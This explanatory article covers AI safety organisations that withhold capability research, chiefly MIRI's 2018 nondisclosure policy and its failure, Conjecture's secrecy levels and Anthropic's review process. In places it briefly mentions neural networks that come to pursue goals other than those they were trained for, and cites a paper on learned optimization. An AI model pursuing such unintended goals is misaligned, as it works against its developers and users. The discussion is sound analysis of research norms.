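# Safety researchers who withhold AI capability insights

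## What does it mean to withhold a capability insight?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers come across ideas that would help someone build a more powerful AI system, and choose not to publish, share or pursue them. They fear that very powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, if they arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Making a useful idea public might bring such systems sooner. The best-known example of withholding is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Other researchers share the fear but think that withholding ideas is a mistake.

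### Capabilities, alignment and the overlap

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Capabilities research is work meant to increase them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from a leading AI company, gives the example of research that makes large language models (the systems behind chatbots) more efficient.

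Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred.

A capability insight is an idea or result that would help someone build a more powerful AI system. The internal policy on sensitive information at Conjecture, an AI safety company, gives as examples a new technique that trains neural networks faster and a specific theory that leads to such a technique. (A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data by adjusting a great many internal numbers.) The research that produces a capability insight can have any purpose. Someone looking only for a way to control AI systems can find one by accident, and Conjecture took it as certain that some of its staff would.

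RLHF shows how badly the labels "safety" and "capabilities" can fit. It made language models better behaved and also more valuable as products, and according to Anthropic the safety community often debates whether it "really" was safety research. Anthropic thinks it was, largely because later safety techniques grew out of it. That seems a fair defence of the work, but it doesn't remove the overlap between safety and capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a similar overlap in measurement. Across dozens of models, scores on many common safety benchmarks rose with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training, so a high score may just mean that the model is more capable. This finding is about tests and isn't direct evidence about where new ideas come from, but it is a reason not to assume that work is harmless to publish because it has "safety" in the title.

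### Why alignment work produces capability insights

Understanding how a system learns and reasons helps people control it, but it can also suggest how to make the system learn and reason better. People have argued about this most in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post from April 2023, describes the worry that a better understanding of networks often generates new hypotheses for improving them.

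A commenter under that post extended the argument with a thought experiment about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Suppose a tool showed how AlphaGo chooses its moves, so completely that you could rewrite the program by hand and throw the network away. The commenter thought that alignment needs about this depth of understanding, and that it would also greatly increase capabilities. In the commenter's view, current tools fell so far short of this that they were probably safe to publish, and for the same reason not much use for alignment. "It's all one tech tree", the commenter wrote, comparing it to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors.

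Others in the thread disagreed. They argued that improving neural networks is hard and many people are already trying, so research with a different aim is unlikely to find an improvement by accident. On this view, interpretability deserves no more suspicion than any other theoretical work on machine learning, and publishing it helps the small field of safety research far more than the large field of capabilities research.

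One case open to debate is H3, a language model design that appeared in December 2022 and is described in *Interpretability externalities case study*. The H3 paper credited an interpretability study from Anthropic as an inspiration. Most language models rely on attention, a mechanism that relates each word of the input to the others. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the input's length, n², while H3's grows as n log n. Lengthening an input from 1,000 to 10,000 words therefore multiplies the computation by 100 with attention and by about 13 with H3.

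So interpretability research can lead to attempts at capability gains, but how often those attempts succeed is a separate question. One commenter knew of earlier papers that had also credited interpretability research, but knew of none that had led to a lasting improvement in leading models by that time. The commenter acknowledged that few advances of any kind last, so a handful of failures is weak evidence, and that a single success could matter a great deal. H3 probably shouldn't change anyone's view much in either direction.

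### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI's own research was more abstract than interpretability. It aimed at what the institute calls deconfusion, which means making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. In the 2018 announcement, MIRI's Nate Soares uses two analogies to explain why the institute could not rule out that such work could make an AI system more powerful.

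Interval arithmetic is the reassuring example. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so calculations pick up small errors. An ordinary square-root function takes one number and returns one number. In interval arithmetic, it takes two numbers that bracket the true input and returns two that bracket the true root. If the input lies between 3.9 and 4.1, the root lies between 1.974 and 2.025, so the user knows how wrong the answer can be. Interval arithmetic doesn't make calculations faster, and discovering it wouldn't lead anyone to speed up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Soares wrote that if insights about alignment turn out like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can.

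Probability theory is the worrying comparison for a theory of alignment. By itself it cannot identify a picture of a cat, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. Nobody studying dice games in the eighteenth century could have foreseen image classifiers. If a theory of alignment resembles probability theory in this respect, it is much less clear that publishing it does good.

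A researcher with a new idea often cannot tell which analogy applies. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what an insight might lead to in five or ten years, and concluded that many ideas close to alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". This reverses the usual burden of proof in science, where researchers publish results unless there is a reason not to. He thought it also justified delays that might be very long.

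The argument depends on how much time is left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. If the methods of 2018 had already been close to producing AGI, a new theory from MIRI would have had little chance to influence how anyone built it, and the probability-theory worry would mostly have gone away. Soares accepted this. But people inside MIRI disagreed about how near AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. A short timeline would also be a much better reason to publish abstract theory, which is slow to apply, than to publish a trick for training existing networks faster, which a company could try at once.

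### Infohazards

Researchers in this field usually call a dangerous idea an "infohazard". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Information can therefore be hazardous even if no harm follows. *What are information hazards?*, a later explainer, recommends saying "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and warns against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. MIRI's phrase "until proven harmless" fits poorly with that advice.

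Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what gets passed on. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because an attacker needs the details. An idea hazard is dangerous even without details. A well-prepared physicist, for example, may need no more guidance than the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb. With an attention hazard, the information is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Most capability insights look like idea hazards, but Conjecture worries about attention too, and asks staff not to reveal the company's interest in a published technique for faster training. Withholding can therefore include keeping quiet about a paper that anyone can read. It can also backfire, because a clumsy attempt to hide an idea alerts others to its value, as Bostrom points out.

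Conjecture also rightly complains that people use "infohazard" to mean two different things. One is information that directly harms the person who learns it, and the other is information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people. Capability insights are infohazards in the second sense, since knowing one need not harm the researcher.

Some writers prefer the term "exfohazard" for information that is dangerous if widely known but safe for an individual to know. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* names AI capability insights as the chief example. In the discussion below that post, its author contrasts such information with personal secrets. People understand that they need a friend's consent before repeating the friend's secret, but a claim that an idea is dangerous sounds more like a claim about the world, so a listener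 who thinks it false may feel free to pass the idea on.

The harm considered here is the early arrival of AI systems that nobody can control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a separate concern, that some alignment techniques could make it easier for malicious people to misuse AI. It recommends that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of that risk. A paper might pose one of these risks without posing the other.

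### From delay to abandonment

Researchers can withhold an insight to different degrees. A later essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, also called *Information hazards*, lists possible responses to a risky idea, very roughly from least to most extreme.

The mildest form of withholding is to finish the work and publish it later. This gives the researcher time to see where the idea leads before publishing it, which can't be undone. Even if the idea proves harmless, the delay leaves other people less time to build on it, and somebody else may spend months rediscovering it.

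A stronger step is to tell only trusted people. A reader's comment below the essay quotes advice that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave on a podcast in 2017. He told anyone with a potentially dangerous idea not to write a blog post right away, but to ask three trusted people who reason well about extinction risk to think through the consequences. If they see no danger, the person with the idea can gradually tell more people. Critch wanted people to start worrying even when the odds of harm were quite low. If 100 people each release something with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Researchers can also share part of an idea, though a clever reader might be able to reconstruct the rest.

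Telling no one is a stricter form of withholding. It removes the risk that a confidant will talk, but it also means no one else can notice that the idea is wrong, already well known, or safe. Critch's reason for including more people was that one person is badly placed to judge such things alone.

The strongest form of withholding is not to pursue the idea at all. The researcher sees where a line of thought is heading and drops it, so there may never be a finished insight to hide. Bostrom mentions investing less in discovering certain kinds of information as an option that needs no censorship or secrecy. Researchers can also do this half-consciously. Those at MIRI reported flinching away from ideas when they hadn't yet thought through the consequences for capabilities, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI therefore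 saw promising not to publish partly as a way to pursue more ideas.

### Jobs, products and trade secrets

Withholding a capability insight differs from several similar kinds of refusal. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company withholds labour but doesn't keep any particular idea hidden, and the company can hire someone else. A researcher can also take the job and give the employer every insight while publishing none of them.

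Keeping a finished model off the market also differs from withholding a capability insight. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main language model, in the spring of 2022 and used it first for safety research. It began offering Claude to the public after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic had held back a product, and other developers might have known how to build something similar. The two kinds of withholding overlap slightly, because publicly demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Anthropic said it was careful about such demonstrations even when it published no methods.

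Trade secrecy is the hardest practice to tell apart from withholding for safety reasons. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. A company that cared only about its market position would leave the same papers unpublished too. Bostrom's terms separate the two motives. A firm faces an intellectual property hazard when a rival might obtain its information and weaken its competitive position. A development hazard is the danger that progress in a field will have bad consequences no matter who makes it, which is what safety researchers claim to fear.

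Whether the holder goes on to use the idea can help distinguish withholding for safety from keeping a trade secret. The owner of a trade secret normally uses it, whereas someone who thinks the technology itself is dangerous has a reason not to, or to use it only where the gain in safety seems worth it. Anthropic falls somewhere in between, because it put its capabilities research into the models that it studied and later sold. A commenter on *some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use* suggests calling exfohazards "trade secrets" so that sceptics take them seriously. That might persuade them, but it blurs the distinction that matters most for judging a claim of restraint. Bostrom himself notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

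Even a researcher with no commercial motive has to ask what the drawbacks of withholding an insight are and whether doing so delays anything. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks when it adopted its policy, including fewer recruits and less useful criticism from outside. Withholding an idea delays little if another group publishes the same idea next month. The relevant measure is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later something happens than it would have if the researcher had published.

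## What was MIRI's nondisclosure policy, and what became of it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to a 2024 strategy update by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since 2023.

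MIRI was still small in 2017. In that year's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) put its annual spending at roughly $1.9 million and said it wanted about ten more research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. Hiring engineers was new for MIRI. Its 2014 agent foundations agenda dealt with abstract problems, such as how a system can reason about a world that contains the system itself, and only a rare kind of mathematician could help much. Since then, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had found research directions that good engineers could speed up. MIRI developed its nondisclosure policy alongside this new work.

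### The search for an alternative to gradient descent

Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent. A program measures how wrong a neural network's answers are, shifts each of the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting network works, but nobody designed its inner mechanism and nobody can easily read it. Soares warned that a network rewarded for one thing might come to pursue something else that accompanied it during training. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes, yet produced people who care about ice cream and video games and use birth control.

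The new directions that MIRI described in 2018 were meant to avoid this. The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", a different basic way for a machine to search for good solutions, which people could understand and aim from the start. It was supposed to apply as widely as gradient descent, but it didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use. MIRI also hoped to make parts of a machine's thinking transparent without going back to older AI systems built from handwritten symbols and rules. And it wanted to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to formal logic. MIRI disclosed very little technical detail beyond that.

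Soares called this "blue sky" research. He said the algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would think the work had no practical interest. So MIRI was worried about where a successful theory might lead years later, as probability theory eventually led to machine learning. It wasn't claiming to have found a better way to train networks.

### Secrecy before 2018

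MIRI was already checking its results for danger before it had a general policy. In September 2016 it released logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives the example of a quick procedure for writing out computer programs that all eventually finish running. A logical inductor learns to assign a high probability to these programs finishing, and it learns this about as fast as the procedure can write them out.

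In the 2018 announcement, Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who wrote that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose.

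The direct forerunner of the 2018 rule came in April 2017, when MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced that the institute would keep some very preliminary safety research out of public view until at least late that year. MIRI was about to start exploring this research and did not know how far it overlapped with capabilities research. It wanted to lower the risk of slightly shortening the time left before AGI, and to spare researchers from weighing the safety of every new result. In a footnote, MIRI recommended a similar norm to other research groups, including small ones and those working on safety. Where there was enough uncertainty, they should err on the side of keeping private any results that might hasten AGI, unless they had strong reasons to share them.

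A MIRI staff member expressed impatience with writing papers even earlier, in a public question-and-answer session in October 2016 (MIRI, 2016). Asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, the staff member said they had probably spent too much time writing up results and proposals, including the paper on logical induction.

### The rule and the reasons for it

On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that most of what its researchers discovered "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" it, usually based on "a specific anticipated safety upside". Showing that a result was harmless was therefore generally not enough unless someone also expected its release to make AI safer. MIRI kept the option of sharing a finding only with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams. It did not name a decision-maker or set a date for reviewing old results.

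MIRI gave five reasons in summary:

- It was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
- Half-confused ideas would be of little use to a wider audience.
- Its researchers would reach the critical insights sooner if they concentrated on research instead of exposition and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to outsiders.
- It was reasonable to worry that deconfusion might lead to capability insights, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about it.
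- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it helped to deal with it before telling the world instead of before telling a colleague.

Only the last two reasons are about not speeding up AI, although people usually remember that as the policy's purpose. A group studying something harmless could have given the other three. Soares also said that he was explaining his own thinking about the decision, and that he didn't expect it to persuade every rational person in his position.

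The argument from haste depends on Soares's view of how conceptual research works. He believed that some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been, so adding people doesn't speed up the work in proportion. He also thought that conceptual breakthroughs regularly come from small communities and spread quickly once the ideas are coherent. MIRI's impression was that most research activity motivated by AGI safety already went into outreach, persuasion and building the field. Soares concluded that MIRI would do more good by working directly on the core problems and explaining itself later.

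Soares used the history of electromagnetism to argue that half-formed ideas have little value. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's research at the time was at best at the stage of Faraday's notes. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had written them.

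The comparison supports skipping publicity better than it supports nondisclosure. As Soares says, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. Faraday didn't need to promote that work, but Maxwell couldn't have used it if Faraday had kept it secret. MIRI was betting that whoever developed its ideas, as Maxwell developed Faraday's, would be on its staff or be someone the staff chose to let in.

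MIRI's own experience also counts against the idea that exposition is mainly a distraction. In its 2017 strategy, it estimated that the benefits of writing for outsiders often outweighed the drawbacks, partly because the process of writing was itself useful. According to the 2018 announcement, writing the logical induction paper made its authors less confused. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that producing *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that develop goals of their own, had significantly clarified its staff's thinking. Perhaps these were exceptions, since people tend to write up the ideas that are ready for it. Still, MIRI lost some of this benefit when it saved time by not writing.

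The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger announced in *What I’ll be doing at MIRI* that his research would stay public by default after he joined the institute in 2019, and that MIRI had agreed to this. He thought that collaborating with other safety researchers and the wider machine learning community required sharing. A commenter on his post, apparently Soares, wrote that a research programme should be public, with no bureaucracy, if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be, but worried that people would reach this conclusion too easily because the incentives in machine learning favour publishing. The policy was meant to remove the pressure to decide early and to make it socially comfortable to decide against publication.

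### Thinking behind closed doors

MIRI's most unusual argument is that secrecy helps researchers have ideas, because it stops them flinching away from thoughts that might turn out to be dangerous. Soares believed that this flinching affected a wide range of ideas, which might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

A closed group saves work by letting its members discuss ideas freely and checking only those they want to publish. Suppose they have 100 ideas in a year and eventually want to publish five. They would make five judgements, once they understood the ideas better, instead of the 100 early judgements needed if they had to clear every idea before mentioning it to each other.

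MIRI supported its claim that closed retreats were beneficial with self-reports from its own researchers, including Soares. Soares called this an empirical observation, and in a loose sense it was, but he gave no numbers and described no comparison with equally secluded retreats where people were free to publish. He also didn't identify a particular idea that had emerged at a closed retreat and would have been lost without the secrecy.

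The retreat setting is another good explanation for part of the effect. In its December strategy update, MIRI (2020) noted that small retreats often spark unusually productive conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and limited length. Researchers who spent the pandemic living together in the countryside also found large benefits in the quiet and the company. A closed retreat combines all of these things with secrecy, so a researcher who comes home with many new ideas can't easily tell which of them helped.

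The flinching is probably real, though, because people in at least one other field recognise something like it. Under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, the commenter Davidmanheim wrote that the passage very much resonated with him. In biosecurity, people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks because doing so might give someone the idea. He thought that having to keep what you think about separate from what you discuss has a real downside.

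### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI predicted that the policy would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers and to raise money, reduce the scientific feedback it received, and stop it from speeding up outsiders' work by sharing insights as they came. It also expected secrecy to bring social difficulties and logistical overhead. It gave these drawbacks as the reason it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier.

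MIRI planned to work hard to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but the loss of feedback and funding and the burden of secrecy would "probably be paid in full". Soares wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, since he doubted they got much from MIRI's unfinished ideas. He did acknowledge a real loss for the few people elsewhere working on the same confusions, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

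MIRI continued to recruit well under the policy. Between the end of 2017 and December 2019, it added eight research staff, with a ninth about to start. This was close to its target of ten and brought the research team to 20. Most of its hires and job trials came from workshops for computer scientists, where it could get to know people without showing them its research. It ran eight of these workshops in 2019. Its 2019 fundraiser brought in about $601,000 of a $1 million goal, and MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists the policy among eight possible reasons for the shortfall. The feedback MIRI lost is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the objections that outsiders would have made to work they never saw.

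### Reactions in 2018

The press treated the announcement as a break with the habits of computer science, where researchers routinely post their papers online. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called it the most extreme reaction its reporters had seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it "generates data for the community about what the consequences are". OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

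On LessWrong, where many readers already shared MIRI's fears, the response was sympathetic but uneasy. Ben Pace thought the policy quite sensible as a way to protect concentration, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the benefits of his three years of working alone. Pace also thought it was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but he found the decision reasonable because MIRI had said it was doing neither.

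Another commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed out that MIRI's analysis left out trainees. He argued that many of the people who would make breakthroughs were probably not yet researchers, and that a young person who might join MIRI in five years would want to learn from its current work. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once its staff understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe. This would have addressed MIRI's complaint that formal papers take too much time, but MIRI would still have had difficulty telling what was safe.

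A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he could see why MIRI was withholding them. John_Maxwell saw some value in separate teams. He described a practice at NASA in which three teams independently write software to the same specification and the final system goes by majority vote, since the teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Independent alignment teams might similarly catch each other's errors. But that requires comparing their work, and nobody could compare an outsider's theory with one that MIRI hadn't released.

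Charlie Steiner raised a serious doubt about whether the central research project could work, though he had only a few paragraphs of summary to respond to. He argued that a system that recognises cats has to be very complicated, and he was sceptical that any choice of mathematical form would change that. He wondered whether researchers could instead build models from reusable parts, each small enough for a person to understand.

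### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

A year into the policy, Soares reported that progress had been steady but slower than he had expected. He felt less confused each week. He gave the example of noticing that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time on his own understanding, and had expected more exciting results by then. He still thought MIRI was on a productive track and would see such results reasonably soon. MIRI was spending around $6 million a year, about three times as much as in 2017.

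In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgment that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. One reason was that it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might arrive, even if it might have succeeded eventually. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a search for new approaches. Some of the project's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. Many, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

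Soares was unsure why the project had failed, and he named three possible causes: poor execution by MIRI, an inherently difficult domain, or a flawed underlying theory. He didn't mention secrecy, but how much it mattered depends on which of these is right. If the theory was flawed, outside mathematicians might have found the flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years. If MIRI executed the project badly, outside engineers might have noticed some of the mistakes. If the problem was too hard, publishing would have changed little for MIRI, though it might have deterred others from trying.

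The project's failure doesn't prove that secrecy was to blame. Most attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail, including public ones. MIRI also thought open research had achieved little. According to Bourgon, the whole alignment field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. That is one institute's harsh judgement of its peers, but anyone who accepts it can't also believe that openness would have rescued the project.

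MIRI's public research from the same years is a poor comparison for its nondisclosed work. Different people did it on different problems, and MIRI warned that its public output was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Most of its other programmes were nondisclosed by default too. The institute was extremely happy with the discussion and further research that followed *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In 2020 its researchers also published Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses may be true. But the public work may have looked more successful because people published what was going well.

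The policy made it hard for outsiders to judge MIRI's progress. They had one optimistic summary in 2019 and one pessimistic one in 2020, with almost nothing in between that would have let them predict the change. MIRI deserves credit for admitting the failure plainly, since a group using secrecy to hide poor results would have had little reason to do so.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading. An approach that fails as a foundation for safe AI may or may not contain an idea that would make AI more powerful. MIRI did not claim in either update to have found such an idea, and had never expected its algorithms to be useful in the near term. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models that later alarmed some of MIRI's staff, were products of gradient descent, the method MIRI had hoped to replace, so OpenAI hadn't needed whatever MIRI was withholding.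 Clark therefore got only part of his data, because outsiders can see some of the policy's drawbacks but not its benefits, if it had any.

### Policy work and the unreleased research

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while giving some smaller-scale support to the research it had begun in 2017. In 2023 its main aim became persuading governments to agree on an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication with a broad audience would support that aim, and research would probably matter less than either. The main reasons, according to Bourgon, were that MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected.

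One MIRI staff member disagreed in the same update, arguing that research was still the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. This person thought the greatest need was for technical and preferably empirical arguments that could convince government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. Such arguments would have to be public to do any good.

MIRI, which had once put exposition aside, was now making communication one of its main tasks. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was expanding its research team partly to communicate better about its results, but he did not announce a release of the undisclosed work or an end to the 2018 rule. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) reported new teams for its new strategy and just over two years of financial reserves.

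Work can easily stay hidden under such a rule. In 2018, for example, Soares said that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is roughly the problem of how a system that reasons by formal proof can trust a successor that reasons in the same way. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI still described it as forthcoming in that year's fundraising appeal, but did not include it among the main publications it listed for 2019 and 2020. Soares had warned that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that anyone thought the result was dangerous.

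The original case for secrecy had also weakened by Soares's own reasoning, since he had accepted that abstract theory was less worrying if AGI was near. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away. But the 2018 rule required a specific safety benefit before release, and it's hard to name one for a project its own leaders have given up on. Failed work can therefore stay private long after people have stopped worrying about its release, and anyone who tries a similar approach won't know what went wrong the first time.

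## Who else has held ideas back, and under what rules?

MIRI's 2018 rule kept results internal by default but didn't name anyone to decide what could be released. Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, adopted far more detailed rules in July 2022 and published them. They show how an organisation might withhold capability insights from day to day. Most other cases are known only from a few sentences that somebody posted.

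### From open source to secrecy

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 review by two anonymous writers. As a student in 2019, Leahy, later Conjecture's chief executive, built a setup for training a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI was then holding back. The next year he and Black helped start EleutherAI, an online community that set out to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in public. By early 2022 EleutherAI had released a large training dataset and several language models.

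Conjecture's plan to keep its models and research private by default therefore looked like a reversal. Asked about it, Conjecture's Leahy said that EleutherAI had never been committed to releasing everything and would not, for example, have released a model of unprecedented size. But he said its members had struggled with infohazards, because people in an open community can't easily contain what they discover. He thought they had done "an astoundingly good job" in the circumstances.

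Leahy wanted people to publish deliberately, after time to think, rather than to make publication as hard as possible. His reason was that a group can still release a private idea later but can't take back a published one. He also suggested why ordinary alignment work tends to produce capability insights. Misalignment may be one of the main limits on a model's usefulness, so even a small improvement in alignment could make the model more powerful in practice. EleutherAI itself continued to do open work.

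### How a project became secret

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) sorted projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list could know about the project. The list could include outsiders.
- **Private:** members of named groups could know, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organisation. Staff were to use this level sparingly because its boundaries were vague.
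- **Public:** anyone could know, though staff still had to use discretion about how widely they advertised the work.

Suppose an employee on a public project thought of an experiment that might also show how to train networks faster. The employee would treat the idea as dangerous until they had spoken to the project's leader or to Leahy, the infohazard coordinator. They could then start a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the idea was, and make it public if it turned out to be safe.

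The coordinator and the project leader assigned the level together. They considered what information the project covered, where it already existed in writing, who knew about it and who needed to. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start that way. But Conjecture told staff they could discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it would help alignment and had only a very small chance of increasing capabilities.

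Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which facts they could share more widely. Staff were to discuss these projects aloud when possible, since written messages leave traces. To bring in a colleague, a member first asked the project leader and then gave everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settled any objections and could veto a candidate even if the whole team wanted to admit them.

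Under Conjecture's policy, a project could go from secret to private only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. For it to go from private to public, all members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. Conjecture didn't need the outsiders' approval to keep a project secret. It was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth as the trusted outsiders, but hadn't confirmed anyone when it posted the policy.

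Conjecture required staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and said it would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including its senior leaders. It promised more leniency for mistakes, so that people would report them quickly.

### Why the lists were short

Conjecture justified these restrictions with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%. With only five people who are each 95% reliable, it is about 77%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, and nobody knows the true percentages, but it shows why even a company of trustworthy people might keep its lists short.

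The same arithmetic makes secrecy harder to lift in larger groups, because every member must agree. If each member of a project has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to move it from secret to private, a team of three will agree unanimously about 73% of the time, and a team of ten only about 35%. A widely shared secret is therefore more likely to leak and less likely to be released deliberately. One reader of the policy noticed this and suggested a rule that would tighten less as the group grew.

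A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, worried about delays, because outside reviewers can take months over something expected to take days, and a busy coordinator could hold up every project. The commenter suggested deadlines for the coordinator, such as two days to answer a request to add a collaborator and five working days to give an opinion on changing a project's secrecy level. They also thought a second person should know all the secrets, because Leahy would find it very hard to plan the company's strategy with nobody to discuss it with. These seem like good suggestions, and the deadlines at least would have reduced secrecy only slightly.

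Conjecture knew that secrecy would be hard on its employees. Many were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues and talked mostly about their projects. The company considered giving people on secret projects a confidant who would know only the outline of the work, and making sure that no one worked only on secret projects. It also warned staff not to share secrets with romantic partners, since everyone would then have to judge whether their colleagues' partners could be trusted. It wanted a written rule partly so that employees could say "I can't discuss that" without losing social standing.

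### Admitting that there are secrets

Conjecture aimed for what it called meta-honesty. Staff who were asked directly should admit that they followed a policy of hiding some things and explain why, but they didn't have to reveal what was hidden. At a conference, for example, an employee could tell a researcher from another organisation that Conjecture had secret projects, even if the employee wasn't on one. If every employee can give that answer, it doesn't reveal who works on the secret projects.

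But staff were not supposed to volunteer this information. Conjecture advised that it was usually "easier and safer to avoid implying the existence of infohazards" and to talk about other work. People who knew what to ask could get an honest answer, but everyone else learned little. Publishing the policy partly made up for this, because anyone who read it knew there was something to ask about.

Conjecture also published the policy so that outsiders could hold the company to its promise, and because it hoped that organisations with similar rules could speak to each other more freely. It admitted that the policy was imperfect and that reviewers had disagreed about parts of it, and hoped that other people would use it to write better ones.

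Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture project was ending. He joined ControlAI as US director. The nonprofit briefs lawmakers on extinction risk and wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. Like MIRI's leaders, he used to focus on keeping his own organisation's ideas private and now asks governments to stop anyone from building such systems.

Conjecture's policy had no procedure for handling secrets if the company closed. It named successors to the coordinator, but they were other Conjecture officers. Former staff may still be bound by their agreements and by concern for their reputations. Conjecture saw that concern as the main reason people would keep such promises. It had also warned that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, but was somewhat reassured that AGI might arrive before this became a problem.

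### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Anthropic has described a more flexible approach, in which it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish and weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI. It has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. It also said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research. Anthropic would therefore judge an interpretability paper individually, but would normally keep a paper about training models more cheaply inside the company.

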